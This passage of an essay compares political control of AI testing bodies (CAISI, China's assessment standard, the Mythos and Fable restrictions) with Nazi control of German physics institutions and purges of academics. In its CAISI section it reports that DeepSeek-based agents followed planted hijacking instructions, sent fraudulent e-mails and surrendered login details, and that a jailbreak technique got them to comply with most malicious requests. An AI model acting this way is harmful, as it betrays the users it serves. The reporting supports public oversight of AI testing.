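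The legal definition may change as well. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new one, which made the deadline 28 November. Giella's account of 6 December still gives the old definition. If Congress enacted a new definition, it would matter more than the change of name, because it could determine which systems fall under laws on testing and standards. A definition based on what systems can do might give evaluators something to measure, but one written to include or spare particular companies would itself fit the description of a rigged standard.

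### What the government may buy

Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on the day the Action Plan appeared. It applies only to the large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that federal agencies buy. Vendors must satisfy two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and its developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

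Agencies must write the principles into their contracts, and a vendor that violates the principles can lose its contract and have to pay the cost of shutting the system down. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to revise their purchasing rules. The guidance requires fairly modest evidence from vendors: an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, user instructions, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies may ask for more, including bias test results, but should avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

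The case for such a rule is strong. A buyer may specify what it wants, and a government has better reason than most to refuse a tool that slants its answers, since officials may use it to draft letters or assess claims. The order also responded to a real failure. In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people after the model had depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as racially diverse. Those images were historically false, and a test could have shown this without reference to anyone's politics. The administration left companies free to sell other models to everyone else, whereas Stark had wanted to govern an entire science.

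Neutrality can also be measured, at least in part. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes one method, which used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same thing from opposing political sides, and the test checked whether the model gave both the same depth and quality of help. A model fails if it writes a persuasive essay for one party's health policy and three weak sentences for the other's. This is close to the formal test applied to a machine, because only the politics of the request changes.

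An agency that used such tests for every vendor would be enforcing a defensible standard, but the wording of the order makes that less certain. The order names only DEI as a dogma, and its definition of DEI includes incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Psychologists disagree about how well tests of unconscious bias predict behaviour. A truthful model should report this disagreement, but an official could say that doing so incorporates the concept. A vendor that wants to keep its contract might reasonably train its model to avoid the subject, and the two principles would then conflict.

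The rule's effect therefore depends on who decides that a model has broken it, and how. A vendor can dispute a result if the agency publishes its questions and scoring. But if an official can end a contract over one embarrassing answer, control over government purchasing also gives that official control over which claims a model's answers may present as true. Developers prefer to maintain one version of a model, so changes made to please a federal buyer are likely to reach the public too.

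### China's pass mark for political content

Chinese regulators have gone much further in turning political approval into a numerical test. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". Those whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A technical committee published detailed requirements for the assessment in February 2024, and a national standard based on them, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but a company that ignores it will struggle to register, and it cannot lawfully launch such a service without registering.

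The 2024 requirements list 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of core socialist values, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, damage to the national image and threats to national unity. Nine concern discrimination. The other three groups cover commercial misconduct such as stealing business secrets, infringements of people's rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

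A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each of the political and discrimination risks. At least 400 questions therefore cover violations of socialist values. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable.

The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should not. In a sample of 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of the permitted ones. The permitted set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so the model has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way, and a developer cannot pass by training it to avoid politics altogether.

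Much of this resembles safety testing by Western developers, who also check for discrimination and leaks of private data. The limit on needless refusals is sensible, and evaluators in other countries could copy it. Every state restricts some speech, but under the political categories even an accurate answer can fail. If a user asked what happened around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 and the model correctly answered that soldiers killed protesters, assessors would very probably mark the answer as a failure. The state is deciding what may be published and recording that decision as a measurement of safety.

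The combined score makes it even harder to tell whether a model is dangerous. Two models that each gave 920 acceptable answers out of 1,000 would receive the same pass rate, even if one failed 80 questions by revealing private information and the other failed 80 by describing recent Chinese history accurately. The American order and the Chinese standard both contain rules on ideology, but the American order governs what the state buys, while the Chinese standard governs what more than a billion people can use.

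### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The Action Plan also directed CAISI to study Chinese models for agreement with Chinese Communist Party "talking points and censorship", and to publish evaluations as appropriate. CAISI released its first such evaluation on 30 September 2025, covering R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them on 19 benchmarks with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's open weights and ran them on its own servers, so the results describe the models and not DeepSeek's app.

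The Chinese models did worse on most measures. On software and cybersecurity, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also planted instructions to try to hijack simulated agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running the American models. Some of the DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent e-mails or handed over the user's login details. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

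CAISI then asked the models about politically sensitive subjects and counted answers that repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. It reported that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. The difference is probably real, since DeepSeek has to satisfy China's own standard. CAISI was in effect measuring how Chinese official approval affects a model, which a buyer in another country would want to know.

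Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Critics considered it propaganda. Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, called it a political hit piece and objected that CAISI had found no hidden backdoor or theft of data in DeepSeek's weights. He is right that being easy to misuse does not make a model a spying device, but CAISI had not reported that it was one, and the hijacking results show a danger to users whether or not anyone intended it. CAISI also compared DeepSeek with gpt-oss, an open American model, as well as with closed American products.

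Some of the report's American supporters also value it for more than its measurements. In a June 2026 letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd praised CAISI's "leading role" in publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, and said its work on DeepSeek let businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". He asked the White House to let CAISI continue publishing, and cited a further evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from May 2026. A senator can want honest testing and also welcome its results for trade reasons. But CAISI's mission includes defending the American industry, so readers have to ask whether it would have published as readily if DeepSeek had outperformed the American models.

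The tests of hijacking and misuse are credible. CAISI used the same kinds of attack on models from both countries, and small choices of prompt or scoring can't explain a gap between 94 and 8 per cent. The result could be wrong, but outside researchers can download DeepSeek's weights and try to reproduce it.

The measure of party narratives needs more caution. A fourfold ratio could describe rates of 1 and 4 per cent or of 20 and 80 per cent, which would mean very different things to a user. The measure also depends on someone's judgement of which narratives are misleading. That judgement is straightforward for the denial of a documented event, but much harder for the party's view of who should govern Taiwan, because that dispute is partly about legitimacy.

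The choice of subject also favours one side. CAISI could ask each model 100 questions on which Beijing promotes a falsehood and 100 on which Washington does. A Chinese model might repeat 20 of the Chinese falsehoods and 5 of the American ones, and an American model the reverse. The two would be equally unreliable, but an evaluator who asked only the first 100 questions would find the Chinese model four times as bad. The Action Plan called for the Chinese half of that experiment. An American government may choose to study foreign propaganda first, but the result can only show how far a model repeats Beijing's line. Finding out which model is more truthful about politics would require the other 100 questions as well.

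## Government control of the bodies that evaluate, and of what they publish

A government that runs an evaluating body can influence its verdicts by appointing its head, choosing which work to fund, and deciding which reports to publish. It does not need to approve or ban any theory, or dispute any result. Stark used such powers in the 1930s at the two institutions he headed, and in 2026 the White House took a growing part in running CAISI.

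### Stark at the PTR and the Notgemeinschaft

The government made Stark president of the PTR in April 1933 "against the advice of all the experts", according to *An organisation conforms*, an account by the research funder DFG of its own conduct under National Socialism. Five months later he announced that the PTR would direct all of German physics. As president of a standards laboratory, he commanded only its staff. To direct physicists elsewhere, he needed control over their research money, which came mainly from the Notgemeinschaft.

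Before 1933, researchers in any field could apply to the Notgemeinschaft for funding for their own projects, and an elected committee reviewed the applications in an open procedure. This especially helped younger researchers, who could pursue their own ideas inside large, hierarchical institutes. But the president, Friedrich Schmidt-Ott, regularly bypassed the elected bodies. The chemist Fritz Haber, who had helped found the organization, reminded Schmidt-Ott of this when resigning from its executive committee in May 1933. Haber wrote that he had always preferred the "collegiate principle" to the Führer principle that Schmidt-Ott represented, and that the state had now adopted the Führer principle and was doing away with both men.

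A few days later the remaining members of that committee also resigned, calling this an "adjustment" to the new political situation. On their advice, a larger body, the Joint Committee, resigned too. The interior ministry then indefinitely postponed the assembly that was to elect their successors. Schmidt-Ott stayed on provisionally and advertised the Notgemeinschaft's past funding of racial research and its possible services to the military, but this did not save his position. In June 1934 Bernhard Rust, the education minister, told him that Hitler wanted Stark in the post, and a staged vote of the member institutions later confirmed the change. By the time Stark took over, the organization had already given up most of its defences.

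Under Stark, the expert committees lost their function. Every award needed his personal consent, and he reserved the right to decide alone. Because he was also running the PTR, he came to the Notgemeinschaft's head office on only a few afternoons a week. Some researchers got their fellowships extended in conversation, for example at a conference. An oral decision leaves no written reasons for a rejected applicant to answer or for others to check.

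Under Stark, the Notgemeinschaft stopped funding theoretical projects altogether. It made numerous grants for staff and equipment to the PTR, so Stark was approving money for his own laboratory. He also spent a considerable part of the budget on extracting gold from the Bavarian moors, which cost many times more than the gold was worth. Schmidt-Ott had published accounts every year, but none exist for 1934 to 1936, so outsiders could not compare the cost of the gold with the cost of the physics that Stark refused to fund.

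Suppose a theorist applied in 1935 for money to pay an assistant to calculate how a magnetic field changes the light from some atom. Stark could refuse without finding any mistake in quantum mechanics. If the assistant then took other work, nobody would do the calculation, and a critic could later say, correctly, that German theorists had produced few useful results. A fair judge, who in the formal test looks only at the evidence E, can still go wrong if politics has already determined which evidence exists.

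All funders turn down good projects, and one who prefers experiments is not necessarily corrupt. Stark's refusals were different because he ruled out a whole branch of physics, the expert committees could not overrule him, and he left no accounts that anyone could use to judge the choice.

Stark also had less power than his title suggested. He asked the government for 19 million Reichsmarks for 1935 and 1936, and it allocated just under 4.4 million for the first year and 2 million for the second. The ministry fought him for control of the Notgemeinschaft. He appointed a new Joint Committee, which included respected figures such as Max Planck, without consulting the ministry. The ministry then sent an express letter that forced him to close the inaugural session after his opening talk. His patron, the party ideologist Alfred Rosenberg, was losing influence, and Hitler stayed out of the quarrel.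 Stark lost the post in November 1936.

The committees did not return after Stark left, and the method of control outlasted his campaign against theory. His successor, Rudolf Mentzel, a chemist who had belonged to the SS, rewrote the statutes to match what Stark had been doing. Under the new statutes, the president decided how to spend the money after hearing "appropriate expert staff", and the minister appointed and removed the president. Mentzel kept the legal form of an association because it suggested a degree of autonomy.

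### The likeness between the PTR and NIST

Hoffmann and Walker's comparison of the PTR with the predecessor of NIST is useful because both were state laboratories whose measurements others relied on without repeating them. The government chose the head of each, so it could change a laboratory's direction through an ordinary appointment, without passing a law or announcing a doctrine about science.

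The comparison is not evidence of how NIST is run today, and Hoffmann and Walker made it about two decades before NIST had a unit for testing AI. Unlike the PTR, CAISI is a small office inside a much larger institute. It lacks the control over its field's research money that Stark had at the Notgemeinschaft. The British institute, METR and the developers also test many of the same models.

In one respect, though, outsiders depend on CAISI more than German physicists depended on the PTR. A well-equipped laboratory could repeat a PTR measurement of electrical resistance. CAISI tests some models before their release, and outside researchers cannot repeat those tests until they can use the model. By then, the developer may have changed its safeguards. If CAISI does not publish its results, outside researchers may never learn them.

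### The order to pause CAISI's reports

The Commerce Department announced its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said in a statement quoted by Axios that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding the most advanced AI. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen 2026, Reuters) reported that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website six days later. The link at first led to an error message and later to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the deletion.

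The deletion by itself is weak evidence of political pressure. Departments remove web pages for routine reasons, and Transformer reports that CAISI carried on testing, so the deletion does not seem to have ended the agreements. But the public lost the official description of a testing programme within a week of its launch.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. It provides for a voluntary framework under which companies may give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before a wider release. It also sets up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Budd (2026) notes in *CAISI Letter* that the order gave this work to the Treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The NSA's director decides when to share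 the assessments with developers and researchers, so a company may need an intelligence official's permission to see how its own model performed.

A week later, on 9 June, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. The article, "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", relied on unnamed sources. As Gizmodo's "White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time" summarizes it, the officials ordered a pause while the administration carried out the executive order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. CAISI was to continue testing and share its results inside the government.

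The reported reason was concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That is a serious reason. A report describing which prompts defeat a model's safeguards can serve as instructions for defeating them, and publishing test questions can spoil the test. The NSA also knows things about foreign attackers that a civilian office does not. In his letter, Budd accepted the security concerns, praised the NSA's expertise, and asked for publication only "to the extent possible".

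His qualification matters because the security argument justifies withholding some parts of a report better than others. It is strong for a working attack on a browser, but much weaker for the statement that a model can write such attacks, since an attacker with access to the model can find that out by trying. That statement might encourage thieves to steal an unreleased model, but a government could reduce that risk by delaying publication until the model is released.

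Rivalry between departments may also explain part of the order. According to Gizmodo, the *Journal* called the executive order a victory for Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and some officials thought it gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the *Journal* only that the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort". Officials fighting over who should run the tests could have silenced CAISI without wanting to hide any particular finding, much as Rust's ministry obstructed Stark for reasons that had little to do with physics.

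### What CAISI published afterwards

The pause was either partial or brief. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July. Later that month, it and the British institute published a joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST also lists draft guidance for evaluators and an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The Associated Press therefore overstated the case when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

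These assessments all cover Chinese models and use American ones for comparison. That would fit a pause that applied only to reports on American developers' models, but the administration has not published the order's terms. The comparisons still include some findings about American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, leading American models took full control of the target software in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did so in none. In a report on competition with China, this is good news for the United States. It also means that the American models would be more useful to a criminal who got past their safeguards, and a report on those models would presumably have put that first.

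*Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI* (Khanna, 2026) cites press reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer include results on propaganda and censorship. Such results had favoured American models in the DeepSeek evaluation, and Trump's own Action Plan had called for this research. If the reports are right, CAISI has withheld or dropped findings that the administration had good reason to publicise, which does not fit the suspicion that the government publishes whatever flatters American companies. The omission could be due to a shortage of staff, a narrower focus on cyberattack or a wish for better relations with Beijing.

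### How selective publication misleads

Suppose an institute tests 1,000 models, 200 of which have a serious flaw. Its tests are perfect, so every flawed model gets an adverse report and every sound model gets a clean one. The government then publishes 90 per cent of the clean reports and 30 per cent of the adverse ones.

| | Clean reports | Adverse reports | Share adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 720 | 60 | 7.7% |
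| Withheld | 80 | 140 | 63.6% |
| All models tested | 800 | 200 | 20% |

Among the 780 published reports only 60 are adverse, so a reader who treats them as a fair sample will think that one model in 13 is flawed, when the true figure is one in five. The same calculation with conditional probabilities, where F means that a model is flawed and R that its report came out, gives

P(F | R) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.78 ≈ 7.7%

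P(F | not R) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 64%

The second result shows that a missing report is also evidence. Someone who knows that the institute tested a model, and roughly how often it publishes each kind of report, should put the chance of a flaw at 64 per cent if no report appears. Most people know neither of these things and will probably find the lack of bad news mildly reassuring. The policy is also unfair to the developers of the 80 sound models with unpublished reports, because well-informed buyers will suspect their products along with the 140 flawed ones.

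If the government published nothing, anyone who already believed, correctly, that a fifth of models were flawed would go on believing it, because there would be no reassuring reports to misread. Users of the 60 flawed models named in the selective reports, however, would get no warning. Selective publication is therefore better than silence for someone choosing one of those 60 models, but worse for a legislator trying to judge how often models are dangerous.

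The distortion comes from publishing clean and adverse reports at different rates, not simply from withholding many reports. If the government published 30 per cent of both kinds, it would release 240 clean reports and 60 adverse ones, as many adverse reports as before. The adverse share would then be 20 per cent, which is correct. In the original case, the extra 480 clean reports mislead readers even though all of them are true.

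A government can bias the published record without meaning to. Officials who withhold only what is dangerous will withhold more adverse reports than clean ones, because adverse reports are more likely to contain details that would help an attacker. They could keep those details secret and still avoid misleading people by publishing how many models the institute had tested and how many had failed.

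The figures in the example are invented, and nobody outside the government knows the real rates for CAISI. The published record suggests that publication depends more on a model's country of origin than on its results. Readers can learn a good deal about flaws in Chinese models but have no comparable set of reports on American ones. The main risk is that they will mistake the lack of reports on American models for a clean record.

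### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June, three days after the *Journal*'s report, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including that of its own foreign employees in the United States. This was the most drastic American action against an AI model so far. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), signed by five Democratic U.S. senators, Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models worldwide. On 26 June the department allowed a group of trusted partners to use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted all the restrictions.

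The department cited a national security concern that it did not disclose. The concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told White House officials on the day of the order that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

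CAISI, which had tested the model days earlier, played a small part in the decision. Fall had reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, and on the following Monday he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer describes a struggle among people with more influence over the president, in which Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access.

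The administration may have been right to act. If a jailbreak gives strangers access to dangerous abilities, officials cannot wait for a published report, and publishing the method would make matters worse. These reasons justify secrecy in the first days, but they are weaker once the developer has fixed the problem and the government has lifted its restrictions.

Without a published assessment, outsiders cannot judge the decision or tell whether officials ignored CAISI's findings. If CAISI had reported publicly that the weakness was no worse than those in other companies' models, the public could have asked why the department singled out Anthropic. A report that it was exceptionally dangerous would have been the administration's best defence.

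Anthropic had also quarrelled with the administration earlier in 2026, when the government designated it a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". People could therefore reasonably wonder whether the company's politics had affected its treatment. Some evidence suggests they had not. The restrictions lasted only 18 days, and on 26 June OpenAI, which was on better terms with the White House, also limited access to its new GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. The formal test depends on whether officials applied the same standard S to both companies, which outsiders cannot check because officials have published no standard.

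### Questions from Congress and the unpublished framework

The senators asked for that standard in their letter of 3 August. Their nine questions to the administration included how officials distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a weakness the developer can repair, and an ability that poses an unacceptable risk. They also asked which agencies evaluate models and which make the decisions, naming CAISI among them, and whether independent experts could take part in the testing. They wanted companies to have notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, and a way to appeal.

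They also argued that secrecy harms the country's interests, because customers who fear losing access to an American model without warning may choose a Chinese one. The letter says that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order, but this is weak evidence, because the company's own news may have contributed to the rise. The general point about uncertainty is still sound, whatever one's view of AI risk, because a company can prepare for a strict rule if it knows what the rule is.

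Ten days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, asking for the specific reasons behind CAISI's changes of leadership, the deletion of the page about testing agreements and the block on its reports. The White House had removed Fall's predecessor, Collin Burns, after four days in April, and Fall left in July after about three months. Khanna calls Fall's departure a resignation in one part of the letter and an ousting in another. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reports that Fall resigned and that no one gave a reason, which does not support the claim of an ousting.

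In August the administration also completed the voluntary testing framework required by the June order, but did not release it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that it was still unpublished on 10 September. That month the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked for its release in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that Congress could not write good law on advanced AI systems without seeing how the administration already reviewed such systems.

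The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Despite that agreement, the administration has declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross headed at the time of the June order.

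Withholding a framework is harder to defend than withholding a test result. The government may need to keep particular questions and thresholds secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. But publishing the rules on who runs the tests, who sees the results and how a company can object would not help an attacker. Unless those rules are published, outsiders can't tell whether officials set the standard before they saw the scores.

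### The move towards the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three unnamed senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A senior Commerce Department official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios about six months earlier to help manage the unit. If so, the White House had a part in running CAISI before the June order, at the invitation of the secretary responsible for the unit.

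On 8 November, ABC News published the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. This may be the October plan in operation or a looser arrangement. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department has confirmed that the three officials moved.

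A White House official said the October plan was a response to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, and that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. The Mythos affair gives this explanation some support. CAISI had tested the model, but the people who decided what to do about it largely ignored the results, and they might take more notice of testers in the same building. The Associated Press also reports the view that being closer to the president could bring the unit prominence and perhaps more money, which it badly needs. The Commerce Department is not neutral either, since its main mission is economic growth, and some members of Congress have considered moving the unit elsewhere because that mission can conflict with safety.

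The British institute shows that evaluators can have close ties to political leaders and still do good work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, yet American developers credit the institute with finding weaknesses in their models. Leung's two roles are public, however, and let the evaluators bring their results to the prime minister. The American arrangement is informal. White House officials might receive bad news from CAISI sooner, or they might tell it what to leave out, and without a formal arrangement there would be no record of which had happened.

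Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. No one has produced evidence of an altered finding. The reported pause in June is evidence of muting, but the stated motive was security, and the available documents do not show that anyone acted to please the industry. Under the October plan, Cairncross would supervise testers whose reports he had helped to stop. He might have good reasons for both decisions, but he would have little incentive to publish a report showing that either was a mistake.

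An evaluator who gains influence through powerful officials can lose it when they leave. Stark was put in charge of the Notgemeinschaft because Hitler wanted him there. Two years later, with Rosenberg's influence fading and Hitler uninterested, Stark had lost both the budget and the post. American officials change more often and for more ordinary reasons. Wiles directed the administration's work on AI for much of 2026, but The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes her as the former chief of staff and reports upheavals among the staff who dealt with AI and cybersecurity. In October Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy, so CAISSI's leaders had to persuade another senior official that their tests were worth reading.

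## Dismissal and political vetting of researchers

A government can also influence evaluations by choosing who carries them out. In a purge, it removes people from their posts because of their party, ancestry or other group, however good their work is. In political vetting, it screens candidates for loyalty before giving them posts or funds. New governments also routinely replace some senior officials, because voters will hold the new government responsible for what those officials do. An outsider may not be able to tell from a single departure which of these has happened.

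After 1933 the German state purged its universities and vetted new appointees. The American cases are far smaller. NIST lost staff to cuts in 2025, and two heads of CAISI left within three months of each other in 2026.

### The Civil Service Law of April 1933

On 7 April 1933 the government issued the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. German professors were state officials, so the law applied to them even though it did not mention universities. Its first article let the state discharge officials "even when there are no grounds for such action under existing law" (translation from German History in Documents and Images, *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service (April 7, 1933)*).

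Article 3 ordered the retirement of officials of "non-Aryan descent". Four days later, a regulation extended this to anyone with even one Jewish parent or grandparent (reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Regulation Concerning the Requirement that Civil Servants Be Aryans*). The law spared officials who had been in office since August 1914, had fought at the front, or had lost a father or son in the war. Everyone appointed after August 1914 had to prove either Aryan descent or a right to exemption.

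Article 4 covered people whose past political activity did not guarantee that they would support the "national state" without reservation. Article 6 allowed the state to retire officials still fit for work "to simplify administration". Nobody could appeal, and people removed under article 3 or 4 with less than ten years' service received no pension. In May the government extended the law to university lecturers who were not civil servants.

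Ministries used the harmless-sounding Article 6 against people who were protected by an exemption or against whom they had too little political evidence. *Die Vertreibung von Wissenschaftlern aus den deutschen Universitäten 1933–1945*, by Grüttner and Kinas, describes cases in which the real motive appeared only in the personnel files.

The exemptions ended with a law of September 1935, which forced out the remaining Jewish officials by the end of that year. In 1937 the ministries began removing officials with Jewish spouses. Friedrich Tobler, a botanist in Dresden, was one of the few who stayed. The Foreign Office, the armed forces and Göring's economic planners all asked the education ministry to make an exception for him because he was an expert on fibres with close links to industry. Party officials in Saxony kept demanding his removal because of his wife, not his botany. Their regional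 leader suspended him on his own authority on 8 March 1945, two months before the Red Army entered the city.

### How many academics lost their posts

The German Research Foundation's *How research and funding were "Aryanised"* reports that the law and the dismissals that followed affected around 15 per cent of professors and lecturers, but also that around one-fifth of academic teaching staff lost their positions. The two figures probably reflect different ways of counting.

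Edward Hartshorne, an American sociologist, published the first count of the dismissals in 1937. He included technical universities and business schools, and his figures stop in April 1936. Grüttner and Kinas counted only universities, where the losses were heavier, and continued to 1945. At the 15 of 23 universities for which they had reliable data, they found 901 dismissals, 21.9 per cent more than Hartshorne's 739. They then raised his total for all universities, 939, by the same proportion and estimated 1,145 dismissals, which coincidentally equals his total for all types of institution.

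| Count | Institutions | Period | Dismissed | Teaching staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartshorne | All higher education | To April 1936 | 1,145 | 7,979 | 14.3% |
| Hartshorne | 23 universities | To April 1936 | 939 | 5,752 | 16.3% |
| Grüttner and Kinas, count | 15 universities | 1933–45 | 901 | 4,358 | 20.7% |
| Grüttner and Kinas, estimate | 23 universities | 1933–45 | 1,145 | 6,140 | 18.6% |

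Roughly 15 per cent of all academics had lost their posts by 1936, and roughly a fifth of those at universities lost theirs over the whole Nazi period. The university estimate is 19.3 per cent if it includes the 0.7 per cent who left for political reasons without facing dismissal. The staff totals differ partly because Grüttner and Kinas included retired professors, who had kept the right to teach until the regime took it away.

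More than 80 per cent of the 901 lost their posts on racial grounds. The authorities classed 645 as Jewish or "non-Aryan", and another 79 were married to people classed that way. The rest included Social Democrats, liberals, conservatives, opponents of Nazi church policy and homosexuals. In all, 560 emigrated, 38 died in camps, by execution or through other Nazi violence, and 36 killed themselves.

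Frankfurt lost 36.5 per cent of its teachers and Berlin 34.9 per cent, but Tübingen lost only eight people, or 4 per cent. Grüttner and Kinas link these differences to how willing each university had been to accept outsiders before 1933. A university that had rarely appointed Jewish scholars had few to dismiss, so a low figure is not evidence of tolerance.

### Haber's resignation and the DPG's last Jewish members

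Fritz Haber directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry in Berlin, where 12 of the 49 employees, including him, were "non-Aryan" under the law. He had directed Germany's chemical weapons programme in the First World War, and nobody could plausibly have called him unpatriotic. His military record exempted him from dismissal, but to stay he would have had to dismiss Jewish members of his staff. On 30 April 1933 he asked to retire, writing that he had always chosen employees by their professional and personal qualities, "without inquiring into their racial characteristics".

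His example did not stop the dismissals. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran his institute and others, dismissed more than 100 researchers. When the chemist Otto Hahn proposed a joint protest, Max Planck, the society's president, replied that if 30 professors protested, 150 others would declare for Hitler the next day because they wanted the jobs. Planck may have been making excuses, but many junior academics did see the dismissals as a chance for promotion.

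The Notgemeinschaft moved faster than the law required. On 12 May its president gave notice to Käthe Schabbehard, a library employee with two Jewish grandparents, while praising her ten years of diligent work, although he could have waited until the end of September. In June the vice-president wrote to the interior ministry that the civil service law did not apply to fellowships, but that the Notgemeinschaft had already stopped giving them to "non-Aryans", by analogy with a law that limited Jewish student numbers. The ministry had apparently not considered the question before the letter arrived. In September it made the ban official.

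The German Physical Society (DPG) expelled nobody until 1938, later than the German societies of mathematicians, chemists and engineers. Hoffmann and Walker say it acted later because it mattered little to Nazi science policy. Many Jewish and foreign members had already left. Einstein asked von Laue in June 1933 to take his name off the list so that his membership would not cause trouble for his friends.

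After the pogrom of November 1938, the education ministry and a group of younger Nazi members pressed the DPG to exclude its remaining Jewish members. Its president, the Dutch physicist Peter Debye, wrote to the German members that "given the compelling circumstances" Jews could no longer belong to the society, and called on those affected to tell him of their resignation. These members formally resigned, but Grüttner and Kinas, who studied similar departures from universities, classed resignations extorted by officials as "similar to dismissal". They counted a departure as voluntary only if the person could have stayed.

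### How the Staffing Unit vetted applicants

From 1935, universities checked the political reliability of candidates for teaching posts. The Notgemeinschaft set up a Staffing Unit that year, under the SS man Johannes Weniger, to do the same for fellowship candidates. Its main purpose was to produce university teachers who would comply with the regime.

An applicant first filled in a questionnaire. The Notgemeinschaft had used one in the 1920s, but in spring 1933 it added an attachment requiring proof of "Aryan" descent. In 1934 it greatly expanded the questions about past political activity.

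The unit then asked the Nazi lecturers' league about the applicant's politics, ideology and character. If the answer was insufficient, it asked the local police and the Gestapo. Some replies were little more than gossip. One applicant had "defended Jewish lecturers", and the unit turned down another for being "continually in the company of Jews and former communists". An informant recommended help for a Göttingen researcher who had supposedly had a hard time in a mineralogy institute "run by Jews". The verdict could also depend on which official replied. One applicant was described as unreliable in one report, but the regional party office thought he made a good impression and might pass as a good German.

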